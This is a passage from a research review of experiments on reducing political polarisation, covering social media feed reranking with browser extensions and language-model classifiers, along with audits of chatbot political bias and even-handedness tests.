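Later researchers have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. In an earlier version covering 36 topics, only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and it stopped doing so when the researchers simplified the wording. Opposing opinions do not seem to backfire easily either. Saveski and colleagues cite a series of survey experiments in which Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) showed people opposing views and found no backfire.

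These studies do not refute Bail and colleagues' result. A factual correction read once in a survey is very different from a month of messages from the other party's politicians, and Bail and colleagues said that they were not testing corrections. But if backfire is generally rare, a single case of it needs stronger evidence, and the evidence here is not especially strong. The Republican shift is about the smallest that an experiment of this size could reliably detect, and estimates that only just reach that threshold tend to be too large. Going by the published figures, the difference between the Republican and Democratic effects is also only on the border of statistical significance.

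Even if Republicans did become more conservative, opposing views may not have been the cause. Bail and colleagues could not rule out that people were reacting to seeing more politics of any kind, or to seeing more women and members of ethnic minorities, whose messages the liberal bot retweeted. They also stopped after one month, so they may have caught a reaction that would have passed. In Türkiye, government critics who followed pro-government outlets felt somewhat worse about the ruling party after four months, but then better about it by the end of the study.

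### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What people saw | Duration | Affective polarisation | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 24 retweets a day from opposing political accounts | 1 month | Not the main outcome | Republicans more conservative, Democrats no significant change |
| Levy | About 2 more posts a day from opposing news outlets | 2 months | Slightly lower | No detectable change |
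| Stray and colleagues, added news | Varied news, up to 15% of the feed | Several months | Slightly lower | Not a main outcome |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About 16 more posts a day from opposing sources, probably few of them political | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Broockman and Kalla | 5.8 hours of CNN a week | 1 month | No change | Some more moderate, then faded |
| Bowles and colleagues | Posts and weekly headlines from one opposing outlet | 7 months | Lower at four months, not at seven | Moved towards the outlet's side |

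The amount of opposing content helps explain why the Facebook experiment found no effect, since its participants probably saw little additional political material. It does not explain why the Republicans in Bail and colleagues' study hardened their views, because the Fox viewers watched about 25 hours of CNN over a month and moved towards the other side's positions.

Levy suggests that the two experiments had different results because only one let participants choose what to read. In Levy's experiment, a conservative who strongly disliked MSNBC would have declined to subscribe to it. Bail and colleagues paid people to keep reading, and the people whose views hardened may be those who would normally have avoided the material. This is plausible, but Broockman and Kalla also paid their participants, and their views did not harden.

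The source of the messages is perhaps the best remaining explanation. Bail and colleagues' bots mostly passed on messages from politicians, commentators and campaigners, while the other experiments that added political content used news organisations. A news report can tell people something they did not know, whereas a Republican who reads a Democratic senator attacking a Republican bill probably learns little except that Democrats oppose it. Bail and colleagues note that political elites are more polarised than ordinary voters, and that dislike of elites may have made the backfire worse. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* draws the same contrast between opinion leaders and news outlets when comparing the bot experiment with Levy's.

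Lira Luttges and colleagues cite another trial with a similar result. Recommending that Twitter users follow accounts with opposing politics made them less willing to talk with someone from the other side.

The tone of the messages might matter as much as who wrote them, because politicians' posts are often hostile. None of these experiments varied the hostility of the opposing messages while keeping the source the same, so they can't separate the effect of tone from that of source. In the Facebook experiment, posts that Facebook's software classed as uncivil fell from 3.15% of what people saw to 2.81%, which is too small a change to test the idea.

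The findings also differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Bail and colleagues mainly measured opinions, while Levy found an effect only on feelings. The Republicans in the Twitter experiment could conceivably have become both more conservative and less hostile. But feelings are not always easier to change than opinions. In Türkiye, the shift in people's views of the ruling party lasted at least seven months, while the fall in hostility was temporary.

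Levy suggests how feelings might improve while opinions do not change. People may learn the other side's reasons for a policy and find them understandable, but give them too little weight to change their own position. Consistent with this, the largest change in Levy's index was on a question about how hard people find it to see things from each party's point of view. Saveski and colleagues found no such improvement without a prompt, but their participants answered after 50 tweets, while Levy's answered after two months.

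### What a designer can expect

A designer who adds opposing or mixed news to a feed can reasonably hope to reduce affective polarisation by about 0.03 or 0.04 standard deviations, which was between half a point and one point on Levy's thermometer questions. The one-off treatments in the previous section typically reduce it by about five points, but most of that effect soon fades.

Even this small benefit is uncertain. Saveski and colleagues describe an experiment by Guess and others (2021), who gave people an incentive to make HuffPost or Fox News their browser's homepage and to follow related Facebook pages. Participants' feelings towards the parties did not change significantly, but their trust in mainstream media was lower up to a year later.

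Showing people equal amounts of news from each side might do more. Levy calculates that if Facebook did this, the thermometer gap would shrink by about 3.9 points. But this assumes that people would keep using Facebook as before, and there was some evidence that those offered opposing outlets used it less. A more realistic target may be a feed as mixed as the news people read elsewhere online, which Levy estimates would reduce the gap by only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

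Opinions are harder to change, and seem most likely to shift when the other side's outlets report things that people's usual sources leave out. A designer who wants to change opinions would do better to add reporting on events that a user's own outlets have ignored than another opinion column. It also seems sensible to start with news organisations instead of politicians. Bail and colleagues' result may be a fluke, but it is the clearest warning in these experiments, and users miss little if a feed leaves out senators' posts.

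Designers also have to decide which outlets to include, and in some countries that choice has political consequences. In Türkiye, following pro-government outlets increased people's satisfaction with how democracy works there by 0.12 standard deviations. Among people with weaker partisan views, it also reduced support for democratic principles by 0.15 standard deviations. Bowles and colleagues conclude that in such a country, exposing people to the other side's media can bring their opinions closer together while strengthening an authoritarian government.

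## Ranking a social media feed: by political side, by tone and by cross-party approval

Subscribing to an outlet from the other side adds only a few posts to a feed, and the platform's ranking still determines how many of them people see. A new ranking can affect every post. Testing a new ranking used to require the platform's help, as in the Facebook experiment that Meta took part in. Researchers can now run such tests on their own with a browser extension, and they can use language models to sort posts by tone as well as by source.

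### Reordering a feed without the platform's help

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, an early version of a paper that the journal Science published as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Participants installed an extension for the Chrome or Edge browser. When they opened the "For You" feed on X, it worked like this:

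1. X sent the browser a batch of about 35 posts, including ads. The extension caught the batch before the page displayed it and forwarded it to the researchers' server.
2. The server extracted the text of each post, along with any post it quoted and the preview text of any article it linked to.
3. A small, fast classifier picked out the political posts.
4. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI language model, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post, such as whether it expressed dislike of the other party's supporters. The number of yeses was the post's score.
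5. The server moved posts that scored four or more down the feed and returned the new order to the browser, which displayed it as usual.

This added about three seconds when people first opened the feed. If the language model took more than eight seconds to answer a question, the server counted the answer as no. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back in their original order, so both groups had the same delay.

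A browser extension can only rearrange what the platform sends, so researchers who want to add posts must collect them elsewhere. It also can't change the feed in a phone app, where people do most of their scrolling.

### Three rules applied to the same five posts

Ranking by political side adds posts from the side the user does not support or moves them up the feed. Ranking by tone moves hostile posts down, whichever side wrote them. Bridging-based ranking orders posts by how much people on both sides of a divide approve of them. X uses a version of this ranking in Community Notes, its system for adding users' corrections to posts.

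Suppose a Democrat's feed contains five posts about guns, which the platform has put in order from A to E. Each has a hostility score from 0 to 8 and an approval rating from 1 to 5 for each party:

| Post | Side | Hostility | Democrats' approval | Republicans' approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Activist calls Republicans child killers | Democratic | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| B. Activist calls Democrats tyrants | Republican | 5 | 1 | 5 |
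| C. Columnist argues for background checks | Democratic | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| D. Sheriff explains why checks failed locally | Republican | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| E. News report on a scheme giving away gun safes | Neither | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The three rules produce three different feeds:

| Rule | Order |
|---|---|
| Political side: Republican posts first | B, D, A, C, E |
| Tone: posts scoring 4 or more last, the most hostile at the bottom | C, D, E, B, A |
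| Cross-party approval: highest first, using the lower of the two ratings | E, D, C, A, B |

Ranking by political side puts an insult from the other side at the top of the feed, because the rule ignores tone. Ranking by tone puts the Democratic column first because it is civil. Ranking by cross-party approval moves the column down to third, because few Republicans like it.

The approval rule uses the lower rating because an average would reward posts that one side loves and the other hates. Posts A, B and C all average 3, so an average would rank the two insults equally with the column.

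### Lowering hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues tested ranking by tone. They checked posts for eight attitudes, taken from the outcomes in the megastudy of 25 treatments: dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, reluctance to mix with the other side, and biased evaluation of politicised facts. They use the term "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity" for posts that express at least four of these. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the researchers changed their feeds.

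The study ran for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, and its 1,256 participants saw their ordinary feeds for the first three. It consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed, so that participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. Afterwards they rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on the feeling thermometer. In the second, with 529 people, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day, and participants rated the other party 2.5 points colder.

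Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 0.2 to 4.1 points for the warming and 0.2 to 4.8 for the cooling. But the two results support each other because they come from separate groups of people and go in opposite directions, as the researchers expected.

The inserted posts came from the feeds of other participants with the same politics, so they were probably mostly attacks by people's own side on the other. The experiment therefore tests the effect of hostile like-minded content and does not show how people react to insults from their opponents.

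In short questions inside the feed, participants also reported being about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts. Both emotions rose by similar amounts when they saw more. In the survey the day after the experiment, the effect on warmth remained, but there was no clear effect on emotions. The researchers did not track warmth beyond that day.

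Participants probably weren't just giving the answers the researchers wanted. About three quarters said the extension hadn't changed their experience of X, and most of those who reported a change guessed wrong about what it was.

It is less certain that hostility itself caused the effect. Every post the extension moved was political, so people whose feeds became less hostile probably also saw less politics. A control group in which the extension lowered the same number of mild political posts would have separated the two explanations.

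The new ranking had no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked or shared posts. People with less hostile feeds spent 42 minutes a day on X, compared with 47 in the control group, and the study was too small to rule out a real drop of that size. Participants liked 4.6% of the hostile posts they saw, compared with 5.2% of other political posts.

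### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began as a competition for new ranking algorithms, or rankers. Stray and colleagues tested three of the entries and two rankers they chose themselves. The 9,386 participants used Facebook, X and Reddit through a browser extension between September 2024 and February 2025. Each ranker had between 1,300 and 1,450 users, and about 2,700 people kept the ordinary feeds.

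Two of the rankers used Perspective, a Google tool for detecting abusive comments that can also score constructive qualities. "Uprank Bridging" raised posts and comments that scored highly for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests or outlook, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" used the same six scores but subtracted points for insults, threats, stereotyping, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities. Each moved posts by about 15 places, on average, in a batch of 50. Despite their names, both rank by tone, because their scores don't estimate whether both parties would approve of a post.

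Of the five rankers, only Diverse Approval used cross-party approval. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both the average Democrat and the average Republican would find valuable, interesting and engaging. Each replacement needed a predicted rating of at least 3 out of 5 from both. The replacements came from sources such as news outlets with little political slant, civil society organisations, state governors and members of Congress. The team did not systematically check the model's predictions against real people's opinions.

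Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict expectations about the parties. The researchers gave the model examples such as Texas producing more solar energy than California and a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. The idea is that people exaggerate how extreme and uniform the other side is, and may listen when someone they trust departs from the party line.

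Add News, the ranker that mixed credible news into the feed, took a quarter of the added posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

The table gives each ranker's effect on the combined index of affective polarisation and on users' reported experiences, both in standard deviations, and on minutes a day spent on each platform. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

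| Ranker | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

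All five rankers seem to have reduced polarisation, and the pooled effect of 0.027 standard deviations is statistically significant. The study's better-known result, a 1.5-point fall in the thermometer gap, is just short of significance at the 5% level on its own. Warming towards the other party and cooling towards one's own, tested separately, are both further from significance.

The table does not establish which ranker works best. The two rankers with significant effects on polarisation look better than the rest, but the margins of error overlap heavily. The estimated effect was nearly three times as large when toxic posts were lowered as well as constructive ones raised (0.042 compared with 0.015), but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

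Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news. They describe their 1.5-point result as similar to the 2.1 points in the earlier experiment on X, but the earlier figure measures warmth towards the other party, while theirs measures the gap between the two parties' ratings.

Four of the five rankers seem to have reduced time on Facebook and increased time on X. Participants averaged only about three minutes a day on X in the tracked browsers, so the extra half-minute with Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic was a rise of about a sixth. X's own ranking evidently did not maximise the time these people spent there. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it does not know why the effects differed between the platforms.

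The study's pooled figures for time on each platform are almost identical to its figures for the two Perspective rankers alone. The study does not explain why, so the results for individual rankers are a safer guide.

Diverse Approval was the worst ranking for X's business, cutting time on the platform by about a sixth, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. This is a discouraging first result for bridging-based ranking. However, the ranking relied on a language model's guesses about approval, so the result may not hold for the approval of real Democrats and Republicans, which a platform could measure from their likes.

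Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that users had not chosen to follow, made people's reported experiences slightly worse. The two Perspective rankers only reordered existing posts and had no significant effect on experience. A study on the social network Bluesky also suggests that a calmer feed can still be pleasant. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), a "diversified extremity" ranking showed people less contentious content than engagement-based ranking did and kept their experience positive.

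### What X's own algorithm does

The control groups in these experiments used the platforms' ordinary rankings, which are not politically neutral. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues report an experiment with 4,965 American users of X in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned people to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. They paid participants to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks.

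Among people who used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved political opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people already using it. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, so measuring only hostility would have missed the algorithm's effect on political opinions.

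Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lopsided result partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds if they switched back to chronological order. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because X users had to opt in to the chronological feed and only about a quarter of participants had been using it.

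If this explanation is right, replacing a harmful ranking may not undo its effects, because people will still follow accounts it recommended. A ranking that favours calmer accounts might have lasting effects for the same reason, but that needs testing.

*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) adds evidence from outside X. It describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 people in which simple changes to how software sampled and ranked posts affected the beliefs participants formed.

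### Does side or tone matter more?

The experiments suggest that designers should pay more attention to hostility than to political side. In an experiment with more than 23,000 participants, Meta reduced like-minded posts on Facebook, and people's feelings were unchanged after three months. In an experiment on X with about 700 participants, reducing hostile posts warmed people towards the other party within a week. The platforms and years differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but the Facebook experiment was easily large enough to detect an effect like the one on X.

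Simply giving people a wider mix of opinions has not achieved much either. In February 2026 the University of Rochester announced a study of echo chambers under the headline *Your social media feed is built to agree with you*, and recommended more randomness in what people see. An early version of the study, *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (Proma, Baten and colleagues, 2024), describes the experiment. In each of five rounds, 163 Americans rated a statement about spending on climate change, read three other participants' answers, and could revise their rating. They then chose up to three people to follow in the next round. One group mostly saw people with similar views, while the software chose many of the other group's contacts at random.

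People in the random group changed their ratings 27% of the time, compared with 23% in the group that saw similar views. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that randomness made beliefs less rigid.

The random group followed people with more varied views, but they also had more varied people to choose from. On the seven-point scale, the people available to follow held views roughly 1.8 points from a participant's own in the random group and 1.2 points in the other group. The people they chose to follow were about 1.5 and 1.2 points away, respectively. So participants' choices removed nearly half of the variety that the software had added. The university's announcement nevertheless quotes Proma, the study's first author, saying that users "become more open to differing views".

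The case for tone is not settled, though, because Add News reduced polarisation as much as the ranker that moved toxic posts down, without reordering the existing posts. The two may be alike in not giving people more posts from the other side's partisans. That would fit the earlier experiments, in which opposing news outlets did slightly better than opposing politicians.

None of these studies varied side and tone separately. Doing so would take four feeds, each adding either civil or hostile posts from either the user's own side or the other side. Until someone runs that experiment, a sensible design would filter out hostility first and then look for opposing views. In the example about guns, the sheriff's post would go to the top and the activist's insult would stay near the bottom.

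### Are the effects too small to matter?

A reduction of 0.03 standard deviations is tiny, and a platform would have to rebuild its ranking to achieve it. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted one of their rankers, for three reasons. The ranking would reach phones as well as computers. People who became less hostile would share less hostile material with their friends. Politicians, journalists and other prominent users would have a reason to change what they post if calmer posts reached more people.

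These predictions are reasonable, but the experiments could not test them. The argument about phones is also limited, because Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to use X only in the browser and removed nine tenths of the hostile posts from view, yet warmth rose by only two points. With so few hostile posts left to remove, larger gains would probably have to come from longer use or from changes in what people write. Some of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps, which could eventually allow a test outside a browser extension.

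### Who takes part

Few people will install an extension that reads their social media feeds. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people to find their participants, all of whom used Chrome and did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. About 62% of the participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The experiment on X excluded people whose feeds contained less than 5% political content, about a quarter of those screened.

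Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the participants may still be atypical. Neither study found a clear difference between Democrats and Republicans in how the new rankings affected hostility, which is reassuring. People who see almost no politics would probably respond less, since a ranker would have few hostile posts to move. Both experiments took place around a bitter presidential election, so the results may not hold in quieter times.

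### Can a classifier be fair to both sides?

Ranking by tone is even-handed only if the model recognises hostility equally well on both sides. In the experiment on X, it flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds. These figures don't show whether Republicans really saw more hostile posts or the model judged conservative language more harshly.

The wording of the questions could cause errors. According to the model's instructions, posts showing a "biased evaluation of politicized facts" may "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which describes most political argument. Requiring a post to meet four of the eight criteria reduces this risk somewhat, since an ordinary opinion column should fail most of them.

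Stray and colleagues also found errors in their classifiers. They dropped one for nuance because it mostly detected long comments, and one for profanity because it flagged too many constructive posts. The classifiers they kept did well in tests against human ratings, but the published scores don't show whether errors affected both parties equally.

A designer could check whether the software wrongly flags one side more often than the other by having Democrats and Republicans label the same posts. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they would not resolve cases where Democrats and Republicans disagree about what counts as hostile.

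### Legitimate anger

Some anger is justified, and a ranking that favours calm could push it down the feed. Perspective's definition of moral outrage covers anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards. The anger of a mother whose son died because an insurer refused to pay for his treatment would fit that definition, as would the anger of many people who campaigned for civil rights.

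In Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, moral outrage by itself lowers a post's score only slightly. Perspective scores each quality from 0 to 1. If the mother's post scores 0.9 for reasoning and 0.9 for personal story, each with a weight of one sixth, it gains 0.30. The maximum score for moral outrage, with a weight of one eighteenth, subtracts only 0.06. But the researchers found that scores for outrage, scapegoating and alienation (us-versus-them language) tend to rise together. If the post also scores 0.9 for scapegoating, alienation and toxicity, the combined penalties cancel nearly all of the gain and leave a total of about 0.03.

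These rankers lower posts without deleting them, but in practice the difference is small. Jia, one of the researchers on the X experiment, told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing anything because of "censorship concerns". The extension moved a flagged post down by its position times its score times ten, so a post in fifth place with a score of 4 dropped 200 places, more than the 158 posts the average participant saw in a day.

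Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. Their ranker's weights partly reflect that aim, since an angry post that gives reasons scores higher than one that only insults. Whether a company should make such judgements at all is a broader question about what depolarisation should aim to do.

Bridging-based ranking poses a different risk. Diverse Approval would not select even a polite post about a grievance that one party refuses to recognise, because that party would give it a low rating. If posts are ranked by tone, people can at least reword them to rank higher.

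Add News avoids much of this problem because it does not lower or delete anyone's posts, although the added news takes up some of the space. For a designer worried about silencing people, it may be the best of the five to try first, if users will accept a slightly worse experience.

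## Writing a balanced answer to a contested question

A feed can show different people's posts about a dispute and leave readers to compare them. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so the company behind it has to decide how that answer should describe the dispute. A two-column search display avoids some of these decisions because it only sorts passages that other people wrote. Researchers use this kind of display as a baseline when they test simulated debates.

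### The choices in a single answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the United States should require background checks on all gun sales. An answer with one case for and one against would leave out people who want to license every gun owner, and people who like the idea of checks but think officials don't enforce the existing ones. The chatbot also has to decide how much space to give each position. It could divide the space equally, or give more to views that more people hold or to views with better evidence, and each of these options sounds fair.

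The order of the two cases also matters, because some readers stop after the first paragraph and the second case tends to read as a reply to the first. Supporters of background checks often talk about gun safety and opponents about gun rights, so using either phrase in the opening sentence slants the rest of the answer. A figure for how many gun sales happen without a check might come from a university or a campaign group, and the answer may not identify the source.

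A chatbot can set out the arguments and stop there, or it can also judge them and recommend a policy. Users seldom ask for voting advice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions such as where a candidate stands on an issue. If a chatbot influences voters, it probably does so mostly through what it includes in its answers and how it words them.

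### What the companies and the US government require

According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should give balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms and avoid volunteering opinions. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives. If a user asks for the best case for a viewpoint, Claude should usually provide one that people who hold the view would recognise and support.

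Anthropic puts these rules into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. During training, it also rewards the model for answers that fit certain character traits. One trait includes the belief that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". A chatbot trained this way will explain the other side's view to anyone who asks, but it won't set out to soften anyone's opinions. Businesses that build their own products on Claude can choose different rules.

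OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) approaches the matter through faults to avoid. The company wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, and lists five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one side when the user has not asked for a one-sided answer
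- refusing a political question without a good reason.

The first two concern how the chatbot treats the user. An answer could describe the gun debate fairly but still belittle the user, which would be unlikely to reduce hostility.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily see them. The order's main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so its supporters and opponents may not agree on which answers count as neutral. The order does not directly regulate consumer chatbots, but Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's emphasis on neutrality in November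 2025 to the administration's wider campaign against "woke AI".

### Testing whether both sides get equal help

Grading a single answer for balance is hard because the graders first have to agree on what a balanced answer would contain. Anthropic's paired-prompt test avoids this problem by prompting a model to help each side with the same task, then comparing the two answers to see whether one side got better help.

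Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The tasks include persuasive essays, jokes, stories and summaries of research. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers. For each pair, the grader has three options: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of more than 50%. The grader also rates each answer from 1 to 5 for hedging (caveats, counterarguments and expressions of uncertainty) and, separately, for refusal. Ratings of 4 and 5 count as hedging or refusing.

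Suppose the two requests are for persuasive essays for and against background checks on all gun sales. The model writes five paragraphs each time. The essay in favour cites three studies, while the essay against cites one and keeps returning to the other side's objections. The grader might produce these probabilities:

| Measure | Essay for checks | Essay against checks | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
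| This essay is better | 60% | 5% | 35% for "similarly helpful", so not even-handed |
| Hedged | 10% | 70% | 40% on average, so not hedged |
| Refused | 0% | 2% | 1% on average, so not refused |

The pair rightly fails on even-handedness. But the hedging result doesn't show that only one side's essay was full of caveats, because two essays with a 40% probability each would have the same average. Anyone who runs this test should therefore look at hedging separately for each political side.

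In results Anthropic published in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 97% of pairs, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic regards these four as about level. GPT-5 passed 89% and Meta's Llama 4 passed 66%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system prompts and the others ran with theirs.

Newer Claude models score higher still. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports a score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The site, which is largely automated, could not find how many pairs Anthropic used or which model graded them. It tried 36 pairs of its own on Sonnet and Haiku, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed between 34 and 36 of them. A test this small can't confirm a 99% rate, because even a perfect result would be compatible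 with a true rate of about 90%.

Using Claude to grade Claude's answers is an obvious weakness. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, the two models agreed on 92% of pairs. But most pairs pass, so two graders would often agree by chance. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

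Developers can also train models on similar pairs. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes one attempt, which used 3,240 new pairs written for the same categories and task types as Anthropic's. This may well make answers fairer, but a high score is then weaker evidence of how fairly the model answers questions in other formats.

A model could pass the paired-prompt test by writing equally good essays for and against background checks, yet still favour one side when someone simply asks whether checks work. OpenAI's test comes closer to measuring how a model answers such direct questions. It has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, for example, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while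 the charged conservative version describes the country as being invaded.

OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias in answers to charged ones. Answers to charged liberal questions were the least neutral. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, but the grader was itself a version of GPT-5.

The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including those about recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If about 5.75% of ChatGPT's responses concerned politics, as with conversations on Claude, the rate among political responses could be as high as one in 575. That would still be low, but the estimate depends on what the grader counts as bias.

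A model can appear fair in every answer it gives while declining to help one side, so refusals need a separate check. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares models' analyses of pairs of legally equivalent situations involving different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. No other model did so in more than 2.8% of pairs.

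### Six models on 107 Swedish issues

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) is a Swedish audit conducted outside the AI companies and outside American politics. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues collected 97 policy proposals from popular Swedish voting guides, added ten of their own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and letters. They wrote neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of every request and sent the resulting 24,717 requests to each of six models in the weeks before the September 2026 election. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the responses on a five-point scale from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it, with a separate category for refusals.

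The models differed a good deal in how often they took a side. In response to neutral requests, OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok wrote mostly one-sided text in favour of the proposal on 50 issues, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model wrote mostly opposing text on any issue. The wording of the requests may explain part of this lean towards support, because the paper's English example of a neutral request is for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which most people would read as a request for the case in favour.

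Grok also differed from the others in substance, especially on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), Grok's texts averaged about +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models' texts averaged about 0. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok's texts averaged about −0.5 and the others' about +0.8.

Chalmers, the Gothenburg university that led the work, announced it under the title *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The centre-left Social Democrats were numerically the closest party to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

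The scoring makes the finding about parties harder to interpret. A party could only agree or disagree with a proposal, either completely (2 points from the centre) or partly (1 point). A model that always wrote neutral text would score 0, so it would be closest to the party that most often chose "partly", whatever that party's politics. The political middle also differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study, all the models leaned towards the Democrats.

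The audit has two other limits. Human coders had not finished checking Gemini's labels when the paper appeared. Every request also began a new conversation, so the audit could not test whether answers change with a user's history.

### The same hedged argument from every model

An answer can pass a test of balance and still give a poor idea of what people think. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by models from five companies with 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 debates in the New York Times. They counted an essay's main argument as unique if it didn't substantially overlap with another from the same group in the same debate. By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments.

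One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced essentially the same argument, that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar. Others wrote that hygiene standards depend on culture, that religious purification is a search for the sacred, or that suburban life involves too much futile rule-following.

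The newspaper's editors invited the human writers and presumably wanted them to disagree, so nine people picked at random might have repeated each other more. This selection can't explain the whole gap, since the models answered the same questions and almost never differed from each other.

Asking for variety helps somewhat. When told to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model produced about half of the distinct human arguments. All five models together produced 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. Many of the new arguments matched no human argument, so a reader could not assume that anyone held them.

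People already underestimate how varied each party's views are, which matters for polarisation. A chatbot that always presents the same moderate case for each side won't correct this. It could also leave out the argument that would most surprise the reader. For example, a summary of arguments for and against background checks could easily omit the view of a sheriff who supports them in principle but has seen them fail locally.

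A designer could ask the model for several distinct positions, but it would be safer to have it retrieve and summarise arguments that named people have made. In the gun example, the model could then report the sheriff's reasons instead of inventing a third position.

### Existing policies and new ones

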